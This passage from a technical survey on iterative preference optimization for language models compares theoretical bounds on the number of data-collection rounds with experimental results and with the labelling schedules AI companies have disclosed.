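The number of rounds depends strongly on how batch sizes grow. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which studies preferences without assuming a reward function, sets each batch's size equal to the round number. T rounds then produce T(T + 1)/2 samples, so collecting a million takes about 1,400 rounds. If each batch instead doubles the total, it takes about 20.

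### Schedules fixed in advance

Work on batched bandits shows that even fewer rounds can be enough when every batch explores well. Suppose the best available policy loses about 1/√t per response after t labels. Let t_k be the total number of labels after batch k. The first batch can lose about t₁ in total, since the developer knows nothing yet. Batch k + 1 loses about t_{k+1}/√t_k.

A short first batch produces a poor policy for the next one, but a long first batch wastes many responses. The best schedule makes every batch lose the same amount, which we can call c:

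t₁ = c and t_{k+1} = c·√t_k.

Solving these equations gives t_k = c^(2 − 2^(1−k)). Setting the last total equal to n gives

c = n^(1/(2 − 2^(1−T))).

If a million labels are collected in three batches, the batches end after about 2,700, 139,000 and a million labels. With four batches, they end after about 1,600, 63,000, 398,000 and a million.

The next table gives the resulting loss per batch for n = 1,000,000. The last column repeats the calculation for a policy whose loss falls as 1/t, the faster rate that KL regularization makes possible. In that case the best schedule multiplies the total number of labels by n^(1/T) with each batch. Both columns leave out constants and factors of d and τ.

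| Batches T | Exponent of n without the faster rate | Loss per batch when the error falls as 1/√t | Loss per batch when the error falls as 1/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,683 | 100 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,585 | 32 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 | 16 |

A fully sequential learner has regret of order √n, or about 1,000 here. With four batches, regret is about 6,300, roughly six times as much. About log log n batches are enough to match the √n rate. Ruan and colleagues attribute this result for unrelated options to Perchet and colleagues (2016) and Gao and colleagues (2019).

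With more than one batch, the loss is lower at the faster rate, but getting the full benefit takes more batches. The total loss, which is T times the figure in the last column, keeps falling up to about log n batches, or 14 for a million labels. The greedy analysis supports this calculation because its error bound holds for any schedule, but its exponential factor makes the actual loss enormous at τ = 0.1.

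For linear rewards and prompts drawn at random, Ruan and colleagues prove that T batches can achieve regret of order

√(d·log K)·n^(1/(2 − 2^(1−T))),

up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of options for each prompt. The number of batches needed for the best rate is again about log log n and doesn't grow with d. Their algorithm rules out options that earlier batches have shown to be poor, and then explores among the rest.

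This exploration needs a new kind of optimal design because the remaining options differ from prompt to prompt: a rule that assigns sampling probabilities to any set of options. Ruan and colleagues prove that, for every distribution of option sets, some rule keeps the largest squared uncertainty in a set, averaged over sets, within order d·log d. The number of sample sets needed to learn a good rule is at most polynomial in d. In RLHF, the developer could learn the rule from prompts and candidate responses before annotators label anything.

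An earlier result by Han and colleagues (2020), as Ruan and colleagues describe it, needs no such design. It assumes that option features follow a Gaussian distribution with comparable variance in every direction. Choosing the option with the highest estimated reward then explores enough by itself. This assumption serves much the same purpose as good coverage by π0 in the two-round scheme.

Ruan and colleagues don't assume even coverage, but their algorithm must be given every option for each prompt. With a language model, the guarantee would cover only a sampled pool of responses, as it does for designed batches. The theorem also assumes numerical rewards and no KL penalty. Using comparisons instead of numerical rewards would add at least a curvature factor. The batched guarantee for dueling bandits also uses about log n batches instead of log log n.

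### Lower bounds on the number of rounds

An algorithm needs at least order log log n batches to reach the best regret rate, even with random prompts. Ruan and colleagues derive this limit for linear rewards from Gao and colleagues' result for unrelated options.

Many more rounds are needed if an adversary chooses the prompts. Han and colleagues (2020) show that the learner then needs on the order of √n batches for n labels, or about 1,000 for a million labels. The adversary can hold back an unexplored direction until the longest batch. The learner sees no labels about that direction until the batch ends, so it can lose a constant amount on every response in the batch. With far fewer than √n batches, the longest batch alone can cause too much loss.

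A learner that can change its policy at any time does better against an adversary, but Ruan and colleagues prove that it still needs at least order

d·log n/log(d·log n)

changes. For d = 10 and a million labels this is about 28, compared with the 166 allowed by the determinant rule. The rule's dependence on d is therefore close to unavoidable in that setting.

These limits all count losses during data collection, which annotators can tolerate, so they don't apply when prompts come from a fixed distribution and only the final policy matters. For linear rewards with a known list of responses, one designed batch reaches the best rate for small ε. This rules out a lower bound above one round for that problem, although more rounds might improve the constants and the curvature factor.

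A lower bound for the final policy would therefore need a problem in which the developer can't choose informative pairs until earlier labels arrive. Under KL regularization, the bound would also have to assume a limited budget, because a single large enough batch from π0 always suffices. The same limited search found no lower bound from 2025 or 2026 on the number of rounds for KL-regularized learning.

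As an example of what such a bound might look like, suppose responses to a prompt are ten-digit strings, and π0 produces each one with equal probability. The reward is one tenth of the number of leading digits that match a secret code. With τ = 0.01, the optimal policy produces the full code more than 99.9% of the time.

In a first batch of 40,000 random pairs, strings with the correct first digit win about 2.5 percentage points more often, or slightly more than that, which is usually enough to identify the digit. After training, the model almost always starts with that digit, so the next batch can identify the second. Ten such rounds usually find the code with 400,000 comparisons in total. Learning two digits at a time takes about 400,000 pairs per round, so five rounds need about two million.

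A single batch of a million pairs contains at most two million strings. However the developer chooses them, the chance that any of them matches the first nine digits of a random code is at most 0.2%. Without such a match, no label depends on the tenth digit, so the developer can only guess it.

With τ = 0.1, the same problem needs only one batch. The KL penalty then keeps the optimal policy so close to π0 that even the optimal policy gives the correct first digit only 27% of the time. Learning that digit alone reduces suboptimality to about 0.003, below the target of 0.01.

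## What experiments show about the number of rounds

Most experiments on language models stop after three to five rounds, and a reward model usually labels the pairs instead of human annotators. Later rounds tend to improve the model less than the first, and with some algorithms they eventually make it worse.

### Scores after each round

Kim and colleagues tested on-policy DPO and three related methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used a reward model to compare two responses to each. They measured progress with AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a judge model compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers.

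The three related methods train the policy on the reward model's scores rather than on win-or-lose labels. Preference distillation turns each score difference into a preference probability and fits the policy to it. REBEL fits changes in the policy's log-probabilities to the score differences, using the latest policy as the reference each round. A calibrated version of REBEL first subtracts part of the reward that the policy has already learned.

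| Length-controlled win rate (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy DPO | 32.0 | 39.8 | 43.2 | 45.4 | – | – |
| Preference distillation | 32.0 | 37.9 | 41.4 | 44.0 | – | – |
| REBEL | 32.0 | 40.8 | 43.0 | 43.8 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| REBEL with calibrated rewards | 32.0 | 39.0 | 42.2 | 42.7 | 43.9 | 44.1 |

On-policy DPO gained 7.9 points in round one, 3.3 in round two and 2.3 in round three, so it was still improving when the run ended. A model trained for three passes on off-policy pairs reached 41.3. If those pairs came from the initial model, as they did in a second test by the same team, the first pass was nearly the same as round one. In that case, the next two passes added about 1.4 points, while two new on-policy rounds added 5.6. The new rounds also supplied new labels, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a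 better sampling policy from that of more data.

In the second test, Kim and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarize posts, and averaged the results over five runs. Five rounds of on-policy DPO did much better than five passes over the first round's pairs, which stopped helping early and then made the model worse. But the on-policy runs used five times as many labelled pairs, so this test has the same limitation as the first.

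REBEL's decline after round three fits the argument that the reward's effect compounds when each round uses the latest policy as the reference, but the evidence is weak. REBEL lost only 0.9 points from its peak, and a win rate near 43% on 805 prompts has a standard error of up to 1.7 points, although using the same prompts in every round cancels some of this noise. Kim and colleagues also raised REBEL's KL coefficient from 0.000001 to 0.01 over the first three rounds, so the rounds weren't identical.

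*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* reports a much larger decline, using the same starting model and 20,000 prompts per round. One of its baselines, INPO, seeks the equilibrium of a preference game and penalizes distance from both the latest policy and π0. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, INPO's win rate rose from 34.8% to 53.7% in three rounds, averaged over three runs. One run was continued to round six, where its win rate was 45.6%, down from 54.0% at an earlier checkpoint. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user prompts, the round-six model scored 33.8%, below the starting model's 36.4%.

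The size of each update also mattered. With steps eight times as large, INPO fell below its starting score within three rounds, while the paper's own method, DENPO, remained stable. DENPO adds a term that keeps the new policy near its predecessor and a second policy that searches for informative opponents. It reached 56.2% after two rounds, more than INPO reached after three, with a third fewer generated responses. The test combined both additions, so it doesn't show how much the second policy contributed on its own.

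### How often the sampling model needs to change

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Depending on the run, they updated the sampling model with the latest weights after every step, every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never. Each interval between updates is one round in the sense used here.

The experiment covered two kinds of task. For mathematics, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained a correct and an incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored several responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses formed the pair. The first two score columns in the table show accuracy on mathematics problems, and the last two show scores on chat benchmarks.

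| Interval between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Never (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 steps | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 step | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps instead of after every step cut the number of rounds by a factor of 100 without measurably lowering scores. The differences among the three refreshed models are within the noise, with standard errors of about 1.2 points on Math500 and 0.5 on NuminaMath. Removing refreshes altogether lowered scores by about five points on Math500 and three on NuminaMath.

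The chat results are less clear. The refresh interval made little difference on AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard, refreshing every step gave a score of 50.4 and refreshing every ten steps gave 43.0, a gap well outside the reported error intervals of about two points. Chat training was unstable at an interval of 100 steps with the settings used.

Even at the longest stable refresh interval for chat, ten steps, training takes far more rounds than a project with human annotators could run. Training lasted up to 1,500 steps, and one pass through the 1,000 prompts took 32 steps, or about 31 prompts per step. Refreshing every ten steps means up to 150 rounds of roughly 310 comparisons each. The experiment compares 150 rounds with 300 and 1,500, so it doesn't show whether three rounds are enough.

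In some of the runs, the reference policy changed together with the sampling policy. Kim and colleagues advise against this because it changes the target of training. Lanchantin and colleagues found that, on mathematics tasks, keeping the reference fixed increased the risk of extremely short responses and lower accuracy. When the reference moves, the refresh interval affects the objective as well as the data, and the runs no longer approach a single π*.

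With a limited dataset, more rounds also mean smaller batches. *Visualising Policy-Reward Interplay to Inform Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation of Large Language Models* (2025) tested updating after every 5% to 20% of the data, which gives between 20 and five rounds. Updating after every 5% was unstable, while 20% gave the policy enough data to learn from before the next update. This agrees with one part of the theory, that on-policy DPO needs a minimum batch size before its error starts to shrink. However, the experiment used a method that estimates updates without computing gradients, and such updates may need larger batches.

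### Splitting a fixed number of comparisons

An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues held the total number of comparisons constant. They trained Open-LLaMA-3B and used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth for labelling pairs and scoring the result. Offline DPO used about 77,000 pairs collected in advance. The iterative version started with 25,000 of those pairs and collected the remaining 52,000 comparisons on responses from newer policies, over three iterations.

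| Method | Average reward on familiar prompts | Average reward on unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Repeated sampling without new labels | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO with new labels | 2.67 | 2.46 |

With the same number of comparisons, iterative DPO reached a reward 0.52 higher than offline DPO on familiar prompts. Each iteration also reached higher rewards than the one before at the same KL divergence from π0. This is a better test than reward alone because J penalizes that divergence.

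The third row of the table shows that 0.44 of this 0.52 gain didn't require new comparisons. The developer fits a separate reward model to the original pairs, then uses its scores to select responses and trains the policy on them. Each repetition makes good responses easier to sample. For example, if the best response has a reward 1 higher than a typical one and τ = 0.1, selecting responses directly from π0 in the right proportions accepts only about 0.005% of them. Dividing the change into 11 steps raises the acceptance rate to about 40% per step. All of these steps belong to one round because annotators label nothing after the start.

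Response length may explain some of the rest, because reward models often favour longer answers. The iterative model's average response grew from 161 tokens in the first iteration to 243 in the second and 263 in the third, compared with 241 for offline DPO and 240 for repeated sampling without new labels.

A larger test by the same team started from Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, and also ran for three iterations. The trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval passed offline DPO's in the second iteration and reached 24.2% in the third. Without the correction for length, the final win rate was 30.5%.

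*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) provides a widely available recipe for this approach. They ran three iterations with 20,000 prompts each, generated eight responses per prompt, and paired the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model they started from scored 10.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, compared with 22.5% after offline DPO and 37.2% after iterative training. On Arena-Hard, the three scores were 5.6, 22.4 and 29.1.

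Extra rounds help only if the reward model that labels the responses favors what the benchmark measures. The choice of reward model had as large an effect as the move from offline to iterative training. When Dong and colleagues replaced their reward model with the one Xiong and colleagues had used, the iterative model scored only 20.7% on AlpacaEval, slightly below offline DPO, and 24.3 on Arena-Hard.

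In the same project, Dong and colleagues halved the training time by starting each iteration from the latest model, whereas Xiong and colleagues restart from π0. Dong and colleagues kept π0 as the reference in the DPO loss and saw no drop in performance.

### Collection schedules at AI companies

Companies that use human annotators have disclosed schedules of between about five and a few dozen rounds, depending on what counts as a round. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a weekly cycle at Anthropic in which fresh comparisons updated both the reward model and the policy. The Llama 2 project also collected comparisons weekly, in 14 batches, but trained only five successive versions of its RLHF model, so it had closer to five rounds than 14 if a round means a change to the main policy.

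*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey, Jauhri and colleagues, 2024) reports six rounds for Llama 3. Each round added new human preferences and new examples for supervised fine-tuning, so later improvements came from both.

These schedules show how much slower human labelling is than automated labelling. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, where a reward model supplies the feedback, a full round takes one to two hours on eight GPUs. The schedules don't show how many rounds a project needs, because a company also changes its prompts, instructions and other training data over the same rounds.

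### How the results compare with the theorems

For the running example, the theorems give two rounds when π0 covers all responses, four for on-policy DPO, and 36 for the exploring algorithm of Xiong and colleagues, or 110 after the correction. Practitioners usually run three to six rounds, which looks much closer to the first two figures. If d is 4,096, the number of features in the last layer of an eight-billion-parameter model, the formula of Xiong and colleagues gives about 44,000 rounds, which would take more than 800 years at one round a week. In their experiments, the models improved substantially in three rounds.

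This doesn't contradict their theorem, which gives a number of rounds that is enough in the worst case. The experiments also don't test whether a model has come within ε of π*, because nobody knows π* for a language model. A benchmark score can level off because the policy is close to optimal or because the policy never samples the responses that would improve it, as in the refusal example.

The choice of d is arbitrary when the features change during training. A developer could set d to the number of features in the last layer, to all eight billion parameters, or to the few directions in which responses to typical prompts differ. These choices give very different predictions.

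The theorem for on-policy DPO predicts more specifically that each round multiplies the parameter error by a constant factor. With a factor of 1/e, the bound on suboptimality shrinks about sevenfold per round. If the bound is accurate, each gain in J should be about 14% of the previous one. In the test by Kim and colleagues, the second gain in win rate was 42% of the first and the third was 68% of the second. These gains shrank more slowly than the calculation suggests, but win rates aren't proportional to J. The theorem also assumes that each round fits its batch exactly, whereas a short training run with a small learning rate may leave some of the improvement for later rounds.

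The largest rounds in these experiments have about 200,000 comparisons, which is far too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply. With its constants included, the theorem requires about 500 billion comparisons per round in the running example.

Coverage may also be much worse in practice. Dong and colleagues cite a measurement from Anthropic's 2022 project in which trained policies, on average, gave responses more than e^25 times the probability that π0 gave them. In the running example, this ratio can't exceed e^10. Shared features can still make coverage good when ratios are this large, but no experiment here measured coverage in feature space.

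The labels don't follow the Bradley–Terry model either. With B = 1, that model predicts that annotators pick the response with the lower reward at least 27% of the time, whereas a reward model that always marks its highest-scoring response as the winner never does. The DPO loss can then keep falling as the policy makes the winner ever more likely relative to the loser, so the KL coefficient no longer determines a finite optimum by itself. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

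Even with noisy labels, values of τ aren't directly comparable because reward models use different scales. For preference distillation, Kim and colleagues had to multiply score differences by 100 before converting them into probabilities.

Using one reward model for many rounds also means the policy can exploit the same errors further with each update. Lanchantin and colleagues saw chat responses grow longer during training because their reward model favoured length, and they had to correct for length when choosing which checkpoint to keep. Dong and colleagues could raise their AlpacaEval score to 44.8%, but performance on academic tests then dropped significantly, so they used human evaluation to choose the model they presented. Human annotators have biases too, but Xiong and colleagues argue that human judgement stays reliable over larger changes in the policy than a learned reward does.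 A decline after round three or six with a fixed reward model therefore doesn't mean that human comparisons would stop helping at the same point.

A reward model trained on a large outside dataset can also make iterative training look better than it is, because it gives the iterative run information that the offline run never receives. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) compares offline DPO with three iterations of DPO, starting the preference model from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as both policies. The paper suggests that part of the performance gap comes from having a separate preference model at all. A developer could add such a model with only a single round of human comparisons.
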